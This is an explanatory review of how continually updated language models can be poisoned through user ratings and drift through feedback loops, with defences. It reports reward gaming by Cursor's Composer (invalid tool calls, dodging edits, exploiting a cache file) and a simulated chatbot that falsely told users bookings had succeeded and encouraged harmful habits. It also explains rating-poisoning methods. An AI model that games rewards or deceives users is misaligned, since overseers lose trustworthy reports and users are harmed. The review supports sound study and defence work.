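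Companies are nevertheless researching models that learn in use. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, describes how to make some of the weights in existing language models updatable without retraining the models from scratch. In October 2026, Google Research described a method in which a model periodically stops taking requests and transfers what it has learned in use to its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats the method as research that Google may or may not put into a product.

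None of these accounts describes a provider that uses test-time training and carries the updated weights from one customer's prompt to the next. A provider could do so without announcing it, and customers would struggle to notice, because a language model's answers to the same question often vary even when its weights stay the same.

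## Changing a language model through user ratings

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. Providers of large language models periodically update the models using this feedback, in addition to ratings from paid workers (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, *LLM Hypnosis*).

### How a thumbs-up becomes training data

When a user rates an answer, the service can store the prompt, the answer and the rating as one training example. Preference tuning on many such examples makes well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

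One way to do this is to train a reward model on the ratings and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Newer methods skip the reward model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which *KTO* (2024) introduced, learns directly from single ratings. This suits thumbs-up buttons, because a user usually sees only one answer. In the version that Hillel and colleagues use, training tries to reduce the following quantity for each rated answer:

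loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The number r measures how much more likely the answer has become since tuning began, as the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its original probability. The number z is the average of r over the answers the model now gives to that prompt, so an upvoted answer has to gain more than the average to count as an improvement. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss reacts.

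At the start, r and z are both 0, so the loss is 0.5. Suppose training makes an upvoted answer ten times as likely while z stays close to 0. Then r is 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.44. If the user had downvoted the answer, the same change would have raised the loss to 0.56, so training would instead make the answer less likely. Developers can also give the two kinds of rating different weights, as *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

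An older method, DPO, learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked one as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to tune a model on preferences without reinforcement learning. DPO calculates r for both answers and trains the model to widen the gap between the two values. The gap can widen because the preferred answer becomes more likely or because the rejected one becomes less likely.

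### Why ratings seemed safe

Hillel and colleagues list three reasons why developers have considered user ratings a low risk:

- A provider combines ratings from a great many people, so one hostile user should hardly count.
- Researchers have often described preference tuning as shallow. On this view it changes a model's tone, its style and its readiness to refuse, but not its factual knowledge. (The excessive flattery that OpenAI reported in its GPT-4o model in 2025 was a change of this kind.)
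- Users can only rate what the model writes, and can't put words of their own into the answers.

Most earlier research on poisoned preferences did not test the third reason, because researchers assumed the attacker could write the answers. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) examined how an attacker might contaminate the public preference datasets that developers often train on to save money. The attacker wanted a model to mention a particular company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, favourably or unfavourably. To do this, the attacker added complete training pairs, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer.

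They added 3,500 poisoned pairs, or 1%, to a collection of 349,000 pairs based on votes on the website Reddit, and 2,000 to a collection of 44,000 pairs of chatbot replies. They then tested whether a reward model preferred the attacker's replies to those people had originally preferred. On the second collection, it did so in 80% to 95% of comparisons, compared with 14% to 31% without poisoning.

Next, they had a language model write 32 replies to each prompt and trained it on the reply that the reward model scored highest. In most experiments, one round of this training doubled how often the model wrote what the attacker wanted. But they had also trained the model to imitate the attacker's replies, and a user who can only rate replies can't supply such examples.

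Models differ widely in how easily poisoned pairs can change them. In *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), the attacker edited the preferred answers in 3% of the training pairs to mention a name such as Tesla or Starbucks. The attacker also added a trigger to the prompts, a fixed phrase meant to bring out the unwanted behaviour later. After DPO training, the researchers measured how much more often each of 22 models mentioned the name when the trigger was present. Averaged over four names, the increase ranged from less than one percentage point to 82 points, depending on the model. Results also varied within a single model. In one with 7 billion parameters, the increase was 78 points for Starbucks but only 4 for Tesla. A result for one model and one target is therefore a poor guide to others.

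### Rewarding an answer that appears some of the time

Hillel and colleagues gave their attacker only the powers of an ordinary user, who chooses the prompts and the ratings while the model writes every answer. The attacker can't reward a false claim that the model never makes, but may be able to phrase a request so that the model sometimes makes it. The attacker then gives a thumbs-up whenever the claim appears and a thumbs-down whenever the usual answer appears. If the provider trains on these ratings, the model becomes more likely to make the claim in response to similar requests. The attacker hopes the change will also spread to ordinary questions about the same subject.

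The attack works best when the model is undecided. Suppose it can answer a request in only two ways and gives the unwanted answer with probability p. The attacker can then reward that answer in a share p of attempts. Each reward pushes the model towards the answer by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because an answer that is already almost certain has little room to become more likely. The average push from these rewards is therefore proportional to

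p × (1 − p)

Thumbs-down ratings of the usual answer add the same amount again. The push is greatest when p is 0.5 and about a fifth as strong when p is 0.05.

The researchers found it easy to get models to give the unwanted answer roughly half the time. Two open models with 7 billion parameters, Zephyr and Qwen 2.5, gave it in 68% and 47% of attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5 gave it in 43%. The researchers did not train GPT-5, so its result shows only that a much stronger model also produces answers an attacker could reward.

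### What the simulated ratings changed

In the main experiments, the researchers tuned Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 rated answers. The simulated attacker supplied 10% of these, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. After training, the researchers asked the model questions without the special wording that had produced the unwanted answers. Some questions were forced choices between a true statement and a false one. Others were open-ended, and another language model judged whether the answers contained the attacker's content.

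In the first experiment, which served as a benchmark, the attacker had direct access to the training data and could attach false answers to plain questions and mark them as good. The tuned model then chose the false claim in 97% of forced choices and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. This is strong evidence against the second reason for thinking ratings are safe, since preference tuning can evidently change what a model presents as fact.

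With ratings alone, the attacker had more mixed success. The first task was to make the model treat an invented animal as real. When forced to choose, the model went from picking the false claim 5% of the time to 51%, or to 65% when the attacker's requests more closely resembled the test question. Random guessing would give 50%, so at 51% the model no longer reliably rejected the claim but did not favour it either.

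The attack worked better with false financial news, such as a report of a sudden fall in the stock market. The model chose the false report 34% of the time without poisoned ratings and 80.7% of the time after the attack.

The third task was to make the model write insecure code. When a program contacts a website, it normally checks a certificate that proves the site's identity. The attacker rewarded code that skips this check and so could let someone intercept the data. After training, the model chose the insecure version in 53% of forced choices and skipped the check in 60% of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks.

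The coding result is the most worrying of the three, because people who use a coding assistant may not notice that its code is missing one check. But the test was quite similar to the training. In the examples Hillel and colleagues publish, the attacker's request and the test question involve the same web service, so the result shows less about whether the model would skip the check in unrelated programs.

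### Choosing a claim and writing it

The false facts mostly failed to appear when the model wrote its own answers. Hillel and colleagues tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with 10%, 30% or 40% of them poisoned, and the model went back to its usual answers about the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the attacker's claims appeared in 16% of open-ended answers, but one user of a popular service could hardly supply half of its training data.

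Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to override what it has learned with a new claim. This would explain why the code spread and the facts did not, since a large body of training code includes programs that skip the check.

The comparison with the benchmark suggests a further explanation, that the effect failed to spread from the attacker's special requests to plain questions. Preference tuning was clearly able to change open-ended answers, since an attacker with direct access to the training data got the false claim into 93% of them using a training set of the same size and with the same share of poison. So users' inability to write the training examples themselves, the third reason for thinking ratings safe, seems to give real protection, at least for facts.

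Part of the gap between the two kinds of test may come from the training settings. The researchers trained the models for the forced-choice tests with one pass through the data. They trained the models for the open-ended tests with three passes at a fifth of the learning rate, because stronger training risked ruining the models' writing.

The attack was also much weaker under DPO. With 2,000 examples and 10% of the pairs poisoned, Hillel and colleagues report 11% for forced choices and 5% for open-ended answers. They call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below the 51% to 65% that KTO produced on the same task. They don't make clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase over the original model, but the effect is small either way.

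*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between preferring an answer and producing it. The attacker in this study wrote the pairs and wanted models to express negative opinions about AI whenever the subject came up. After DPO training in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned, a model with 2.8 billion parameters assigned a higher probability to the attacker's answer in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, and one with 7 billion did so in 99.6%. But when the models answered new prompts about AI, only 30% of the smaller model's answers and 7% of the larger one's expressed the negative opinion, compared with 1% before training.

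The study suggests that this happens because DPO rewards only the gap in likelihood between two answers. Suppose a model originally writes answer A once in a million attempts and answer B once in a thousand. If training leaves A's likelihood unchanged but makes B a million times rarer, the model becomes a thousand times more likely to write A than B, but it still writes A only once in a million attempts.

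However, a provider could not rely on DPO for protection. Fu and colleagues also used it, and some of their models mentioned the attacker's chosen names in most answers when a trigger was present. Their attacker wrote the preferred answers and could use a trigger, so the weak results in the ratings experiment may be due more to what the attacker there could control than to the training method.

### Number or share

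The first reason to think ratings were safe was that honest ratings would dilute hostile ones. This holds only if an attack's success depends on the share of training examples that are poisoned, in which case a service becomes safer as it gains users. If success depends on the number of poisoned examples instead, a hundred hostile ratings do as much damage among a million honest ones as among a thousand.

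Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number matters more. Their results for false financial news in forced-choice questions include these three cases:

| Poisoned ratings | Ordinary ratings | Poisoned share | Model chooses the false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 34% |
| 200 | 1,800 | 10% | 80.7% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 73% |

The third case has half as many poisoned ratings as the second, and they make up about a tenth as large a share of all ratings, yet the attack weakened by less than eight points. The researchers suggest that poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ratings of unrelated answers push it in other directions and so don't cancel the attack.

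They also cite a much larger study of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted documents in the training text in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, so that the model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

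Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models on example answers. Their attack taught a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to it.

Souly and colleagues did not test preference tuning, and their results may not apply to ratings. Their attacker wrote all of the poisoned text and the model trained to reproduce it, whereas a rating can only make the model's own answers more or less likely. Their attacker also used a trigger that was absent from the clean data, so training on those data did not teach the model to ignore it. Someone who wants a false answer to an ordinary question lacks this advantage, because honest users may ask the same question and reward the true answer.

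The ratings experiment did not test how well honest ratings on the attacker's subject counteract hostile ones. Its ordinary ratings came from a general collection and, according to the researchers, had little to do with that subject. In the drifting detector, honest traffic held the centre back because it directly affected the same number as the attacker's traffic. Honest ratings of the question an attacker targets should work in a similar way. If 100 hostile ratings and 900 honest ones concern the same question, the attacker supplies 10% of the relevant evidence, however many millions of ratings the service collects on other subjects. Subjects that few honest users ask about are therefore probably easier to poison than popular ones.

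Other studies of preference data suggest that the share of poisoned pairs can matter. Fu and colleagues varied it from 0.01% to 5% and found that the name the attacker was promoting appeared exponentially more often as the share grew. According to their fitted formula for one 8-billion-parameter model, each additional percentage point of poisoned pairs made mentions of Tesla about four times as frequent. But the training set stayed the same size, so the number and share of poisoned pairs rose together, and the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. In an earlier study, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to plant a trigger that would make a model comply with any harmful request. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), that attack failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned.

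Clean data can even help an attacker who uses a trigger, such as a user's name. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer in German, had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, and trained a fresh copy of the model on the lists. The copy never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 similar lists to the training data, written for other users by a model without the instruction, the copy answered in German to 72% of later prompts that mentioned Michael. The clean lists apparently taught it that the name, not the task, distinguished the German-instructed model's lists. In this experiment, the effect required at least about 500 of the lists written for Michael.

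Clarke and colleagues' explanation suggests how honest ratings might affect the attack on ratings, though they did not test preference tuning either. An attacker who uses specially worded requests gives the model an obvious feature to associate with the false answer. Honest ratings of plainly worded questions could then teach the model to give the false answer only when a request contains the special wording. This would leave a hidden weakness in the model but protect people who ask in the usual way.

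### From a simulation to a rating button

Even if a fixed number of hostile ratings is enough to change a model, only those that reach the training set count. If a provider collects far more ratings than it needs and trains on a random 1% of them, an attacker would have to submit about 10,000 to get 100 into the training set. Filters and limits on how much one account can contribute would make this even harder.

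Hillel and colleagues first measured how often models gave the unwanted answers, then used a script to assemble the training examples and assign the ratings. They did not send ratings through any provider's system. The models were small, and tuning took less than an hour on one processor. A commercial provider would probably mix user ratings with other training data, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have safeguards they could not examine.

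The paper describes the attack as something a single user could do. The figures for forced choices and insecure code make this plausible for a service that trains on ratings without screening them, since one person could submit 100 or 200 ratings in a few days. But most people ask a chatbot for open-ended answers, and the only run with a clear effect on false facts in such answers needed 5,000 poisoned examples.

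## Feedback loops between a continually updated model and its users

A model that retrains on its users' reactions can change a great deal without anyone poisoning it. Its answers affect what people ask next, how they rate the replies and whether they come back, and the next version learns from all of this. If users even slightly prefer one kind of answer, each update can move the model further toward it.

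### How a small preference accumulates

Take an invented example. People ask a chatbot what it thinks of their business plans, and it can either praise a plan (an agreeable answer) or point out its faults (a candid one). Users approve of 90% of agreeable answers and 80% of candid ones. At first, 20% of the answers are agreeable, so the odds of an agreeable answer are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Suppose each update multiplies these odds by e raised to twice the gap in approval, which is e^0.2, or about 1.22. Then

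odds after n updates = 0.25 × e^(0.2n)

For 80% of the answers to be agreeable, the odds have to reach 4, which is 16 times their starting value. This takes ln(16)/0.2 = 13.9 updates, so the model reaches 80% at the fourteenth update. With one update every five hours, that takes about three days. With one update a month, it would take more than a year.

An operator who watched only the approval rate would see it rise from 82% to 88% and might conclude that the chatbot was improving. All the users have rated honestly, and most approve of candid answers too. The model changes so much because every update shifts it in the same direction and nothing counteracts the shift.

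The result would count as sycophancy as defined in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a tendency to affirm what users say or imply even when it conflicts with the facts or good judgment. The paper proves that preference training increases this tendency when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's high-scoring answers, as in the example, where agreeable answers make up 20% of all answers at the start but 22% of the approved ones. The paper also derives a correction that keeps the model as close as possible to the usual result of training while preventing sycophancy from rising above its original level.

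### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o became noticeably more sycophantic after a single update, which the company released over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

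OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, which measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

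More invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose candid answers score 0.2 higher than agreeable ones on the main signal, while agreeable answers score 0.1 higher on user ratings. If the ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the overall advantage of an agreeable answer is

0.1w − 0.2(1 − w) = 0.3w − 0.2

This is negative while w is below two thirds, so training favours candour. Raising w from 0.6 to 0.7 makes it positive, so training favours flattery, even though the main signal still favours candid answers as much as before.

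OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the new signal. Preference training may not be the only source of the problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 openly available model versions at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a correct answer when a user objected. Every version with further training did so to some extent, and this training included learning from example answers as well as from preferences.

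OpenAI had an update gate, but much of it relied on users' approval. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use. A model trained to win users' approval is likely to do well on these measures, even if it has become worse in ways that users enjoy. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions.

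By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use that GPT-4o was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company as admitting it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### Composer's five-hour cycle

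Cursor's Composer can go through this feedback loop every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor measured modest gains in kept edits and user satisfaction, and a 10.3% fall in response time. But Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error or say how many updates produced these improvements.

Cursor also describes two ways Composer learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. One involved tool calls, which the model must write in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the model has a 20% chance of completing a task. Attempting the task then scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call scores 0 because the example is discarded. Composer began to produce invalid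 calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor stopped this by counting such calls as negative examples.

The other problem was that Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the request, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made. Clarifying questions are often useful, but the reward did not become less favourable to them as Composer asked more, and the share of responses that contained edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

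A model can improve by making fewer suggestions. Cursor reported that a new version of its Tab model, trained on users' reactions, made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted a 28% higher share of them. For the same amount of editing, the number of accepted suggestions would hardly have changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers were getting about as much help with fewer interruptions. A drop in activity alone does not show whether a model has become more selective or has only learned to avoid being scored.

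Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in a live product than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will notice and complain. This is plausible for code, which often fails visibly. It is less reassuring for advice and opinions, because a user who enjoys a flattering answer has no reason to complain. They say their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, but GPT-4o's users did seem to want the new version when they first tried it.

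Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor's announcement, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, does not mention retraining on live interactions, so it is unclear whether the five-hour cycle continued. It describes training on 25 times as many artificial tasks as the previous model, with written hints at the points where the model had gone wrong. A model can evidently exploit its reward even when it trains on artificial tasks instead of interactions with real users. In one task, the model had to rebuild a deleted program feature, and it recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file.

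### When a model changes the people who train it

In the business plan example, the same people kept rating answers and their tastes stayed the same, but real users can leave or change their minds. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analyses users' comments, found that some people who noticed flattery stopped chatting with the chatbot and used it only for practical tasks. Another user wrote that loneliness leads people to start accepting the flattery. These comments show that both reactions occur, but not how common they are.

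The loop can speed up when some users leave. Suppose half of the users approve of every agreeable answer and 70% of candid ones, while the other half approve of 80% of agreeable answers and 90% of candid ones. The averages are still 90% and 80%. If half of the users who prefer candour then leave, and nobody's preferences change, the gap in approval widens from 10 points to about 17. The shift from 20% to 80% agreeable answers then takes nine updates instead of 14.

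*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that alter their own future inputs in this way. A news service that tries to predict what people will click can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its readers more predictable, for example by driving away those with varied interests. The designers wanted only better predictions, but the score rewards both. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change the readers hidden if the learning method would not learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

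They tested when the incentive is revealed with a small game that a learner plays against its own previous move. The learner's reward in each round is:

| Move now | After cooperating last round | After defecting last round |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cooperate | 0 | −1 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always defects therefore earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers trained the learners to maximise only the current round's reward, so the learners should have defected. Cooperation in this game stands for unwanted behaviour, because the learner gives up reward now to change the situation it will face later.

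With ordinary training, the learners almost always defected. Cooperation often spread after the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The effect was strongest in large populations. Learners that had been cooperating entered each round in a better position, so they tended to score higher and be copied, without any learner having to plan ahead. Even without selection, Q-learning, a common learning method, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs because it wrongly attributed the benefit of its previous move to its current one.

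The same selection step had a similar effect in a simulated news service. Showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return, so the readership changed even under ordinary training. With selection among 20 learners, predictions became accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually had only one type of reader.

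A company that tries several versions of a chatbot on separate groups of users and keeps the version with the best ratings is also running a selection step. If the trial lasts long enough for a version to change its group's habits or drive away its critics, it may get the best ratings partly for that reason. Krueger and colleagues propose moving learners between environments so that none benefits from the changes it has caused. For chatbots, this would mean moving users between versions. Their method greatly reduced cooperation in the game but did not work well in the simulated news service.

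### Treating susceptible users differently

A chatbot can earn more approval by answering different people differently, without changing its whole audience. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

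In one setting, simulated users told the chatbot about a harmful habit they wanted to continue, such as taking drugs. Some approved of answers that encouraged the habit, and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others sound advice. It told the groups apart by cues in the conversation, such as signs that a person depended heavily on the chatbot.

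The ratings of the other 98% gave little protection because the model could give different users different answers. With a single answer for everyone, encouragement would have lost far more approval than it gained. Once the model can recognise the susceptible users, their own ratings determine what they receive. The cues that identify them work like an attacker's trigger phrase, except that nobody planted them. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, probably because they contained few of these cues.

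The chatbot also learned to deceive users in a setting where it tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the false claims stopped, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking at all. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did not help much in the advice setting either, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.

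Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. These models are all old, and no one appears to have published a direct replication on newer ones. A more serious limitation is that the users were simulated. The researchers chose what the susceptible users would reward, and acknowledge that some of their settings were unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can learn to single out a small minority of users who reliably reward harmful answers, but it did not measure how many real users do this.

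### How large a group has to be

People who understand the loop can also use it deliberately. In the business plan example, suppose a share f of the raters reject every agreeable answer and approve every candid one, while everyone else rates as before. The gap in approval becomes

0.1(1 − f) − f = 0.1 − 1.1f

At f = 1/11, or about 9%, the gap is zero and the drift stops. A larger group would make the model more candid. If 10% of the raters instead approved every agreeable answer and rejected every candid one, the gap would grow to 0.19, and the shift to 80% agreeable answers would take eight updates instead of 14. A smaller group can reverse the gap when it is narrower among ordinary users, and about 1% of the raters would be enough for a gap of one percentage point.

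Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, analyse a group that changes its members' own data to influence what a company's model learns. The smallest share of the population that can achieve a given goal is the group's critical mass. In one version, the members add an unusual feature, or signal, to their data and attach a label of their choice. They want the model to give that label to anything that carries the signal. If the company trains the best possible classifier, the group's success rate is at least

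1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α)/α

Here α is the group's share of the population, and ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the signal. Δ measures how strongly those ordinary data favour a different label, and it is at most 1. If one ordinary example in 10,000 carries the signal and Δ is 1, a group of about 0.1% of the population can guarantee 90% success. If one in 100 carries it, the group must be about 9% of the population. The group needs to outweigh only the data that share its signal, so a very small group can succeed when the signal is rare.

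Hardt and colleagues tested whether a group of users could steer a model by altering their own data. They used nearly 30,000 CVs from a platform for freelancers and a language model that tagged each CV with up to ten computing skills. The group inserted a rare dash after every 20 words in its members' CVs and changed their skill labels. Altering fewer than 125 CVs, or 0.5% of the 25,000 used for training, was enough to control which skills the model assigned whenever a CV contained the dash.

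Freelancers can usually edit their own text but not the labels that a company trains on. When the group could change only the text, it needed to edit about 10% of the CVs that already had the chosen skill, or 1% to 5% of the whole training set. The model then usually included that skill among its answers but did not consistently rank it first.

These results concern a classifier trained once. Hardt and colleagues also analyse a model that learns step by step from a group that can see its current parameters and adjust the data each time. The group's data must cancel the effect of the honest data on each update and also move the model in the direction the group wants. To keep the model from changing at all, a group of 1% would have to supply data with 99 times as much effect per person as everyone else's. Steering the model this way is possible only if the effect of the honest data stays small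 throughout, and few users could read the parameters or calculate the right data.

Real groups also have to recruit people and get them to do the same thing. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that inconsistency among members reduces a group's influence, particularly when it affects the labels, so organisers may do better with a small, well-coordinated group than with a large, disorderly one. Recruitment is hard because people who stay out may still benefit. Suppose the group's success is measured from 0 to 1, outsiders get 80% of the benefit, and joining carries a burden of 0.1 on the same scale. By Hardt and colleagues' formula, joining is worthwhile only once the group's success exceeds 0.1/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5. Until then, someone has to compensate members, or they need other reasons to join.

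### Attack, protest and preference

Three users can give a thumbs-down to the same flattering answer for different reasons, and the update rule receives the same input from all three. One might dislike flattery. Another might have agreed with fellow customers to reject flattering answers until the company changes its chatbot. The third might work for a competitor and reject every good answer, whatever its style, to make the product worse.

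The person who dislikes flattery is expressing an ordinary preference. They rate the answer honestly, and any effect on the model is a by-product. The customers' campaign is an organised protest, because its members choose their ratings for their combined effect on the model. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) places such campaigns in a wider tradition of "data leverage", which includes data strikes, where people withhold their data from a company. The competitor's employee is carrying out an attack, because they aim to harm the operator or other users by giving the model false ratings.

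Protest and attack can use the same techniques, and coordination alone does not distinguish them, since a competitor can act alone or hire a crowd. Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because the members are pursuing legitimate interests that differ from the company's, but acknowledge its technical similarity to data poisoning. If poisoning means choosing inputs to change what a model learns, both protest and attack qualify.

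The more useful questions are what the group wants and who is harmed. Freelancers who stop a platform from penalising short CVs may be correcting an unfair rule. But those who use a hidden dash to get a tag for a skill they lack mislead employers and push qualified competitors down the list, even if everyone in the group needs the work.

A search for coordinated accounts may flag protesters along with attackers, and it does not detect the influence of ordinary users' preferences. OpenAI has not attributed GPT-4o's flattery to any campaign, so removing coordinated ratings would probably not have prevented it. OpenAI would instead have had to give honest ratings less weight or measure something other than whether users liked the answers.

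## Defences that limit what an outside input can change

Most defences limit what any outsider can do, because an operator often can't tell an attack from a protest or an ordinary preference. The operator can screen inputs as they arrive, cap how much each one changes the model, check an update before it takes effect, or restore an earlier version afterwards.

### Screening inputs

Screening removes suspicious inputs before the model learns from them. NIST (2025) lists several methods, such as looking for outliers or grouping similar examples so that poisoned ones end up together. Nelson and colleagues, who attacked the SpamBayes filter, also proposed a more direct test, in which the operator adds each example to the training set in turn and excludes it if the model's accuracy falls.

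Such tests stop crude attacks, but subtle ones can pass. Suppose 100 poisoned examples would together cause 50 extra mistakes on a test of 1,000 questions. That averages half a mistake per example, so many of the examples would change no answers when tested alone. The method is also slow, because the operator has to retrain the model for every example.

An attacker can also disguise hostile data as an ordinary change. Industrial plant operators often retrain their attack detectors on data from the running plant, because its normal signals drift. NIST describes how an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during this retraining, so that the detector later misses a real attack. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues found that some poisoned training data for language models survived eleven data-level defences.

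Stricter screening removes some of the model's most useful data. A car's first pictures of snow are outliers, but they are also what it most needs to learn from. A screen that compares inputs with the original training data may reject those pictures. If the operator compares inputs with the current model instead, an attacker can shift the standard, as in the drifting detector example.

### Capping the influence of each input

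A cap allows the model to learn from a hostile input, but only a little. If no input can move a parameter by more than c, and an attacker gets k inputs accepted before the next review, then

displacement ≤ k × c

With c = 0.01 and k = 200, the attacker can move the parameter by at most 2. Halving c reduces this to 1, but it also slows learning from honest inputs. If conditions change and the best value of the parameter rises by 1, the parameter needs at least 100 honest updates to reach it with the original cap and at least 200 with the lower one.

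Reviewing the model twice as often also halves the attacker's reach, because k falls to 100, and it doesn't slow honest learning between reviews. But it takes more staff or computing time, and helps only if reviewers notice the damage and reverse it.

The limit of 2 applies to each parameter separately. In a model with a million parameters, a single input could move all of them by 0.01, a total distance of 0.01 × √1,000,000, or 10. An operator can prevent this by capping the length of the whole update.

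Other methods limit influence less directly. MedBN, for example, replaces a mean with a median so that one extreme picture has little effect. An operator can also divide the training examples among 50 models and let them vote. Each example then trains only one model, so it can change at most one vote. If 35 models give one answer and 15 give another, nine poisoned examples can't change the result. The drawback is that each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data.

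In differential privacy, the operator adds random noise during training so that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.1 for one example, 2.7 for ten and 22,000 for 100, so the guarantee is useful against a few poisoned examples but almost worthless against 100. NIST warns that models trained this way may also be less accurate.

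### Penalising large changes

Instead of setting a hard cap, an operator can penalise the model for moving away from its previous version. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study models that learn from a series of data sets in this way. Each update minimises

error on the new data + penalty for moving away from the old model

If a one-number model is trained with a squared error and a squared penalty of strength h on change from its current value, it moves 1/(1 + h) of the way towards the value that best fits the new data. With h = 19, it moves 5% of the way, the same as with a learning rate of 0.05. An attacker can still move the model a long way by supplying an extreme value, so the operator also has to limit the inputs.

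Hu and Duan's version sets a different penalty for each direction the model can move in, to protect the directions where small changes to the data would do the most harm. This helps against an attacker who adds a limited amount of noise to many data sets without shifting their average. In a test on small photographs, the model lost less accuracy than with a standard penalty.

The penalty doesn't reliably stop an attacker who shifts the average. Hu and Duan prove that if the attacker shifts a constant share of the data sets, in some cases no choice of penalty can guarantee that the model settles on the right answer. The shifted data can look just like a real change in the world, so a penalty strong enough to keep out the attack would also keep out the change.

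Stored clean examples can partly prevent new data from steering a model. In one set of experiments, a method that trained on such examples alongside the new data resisted occasional shifts better than a standard penalty did. But it performed much worse when the attacker frequently added carefully chosen noise to the data.

### When one person has many accounts

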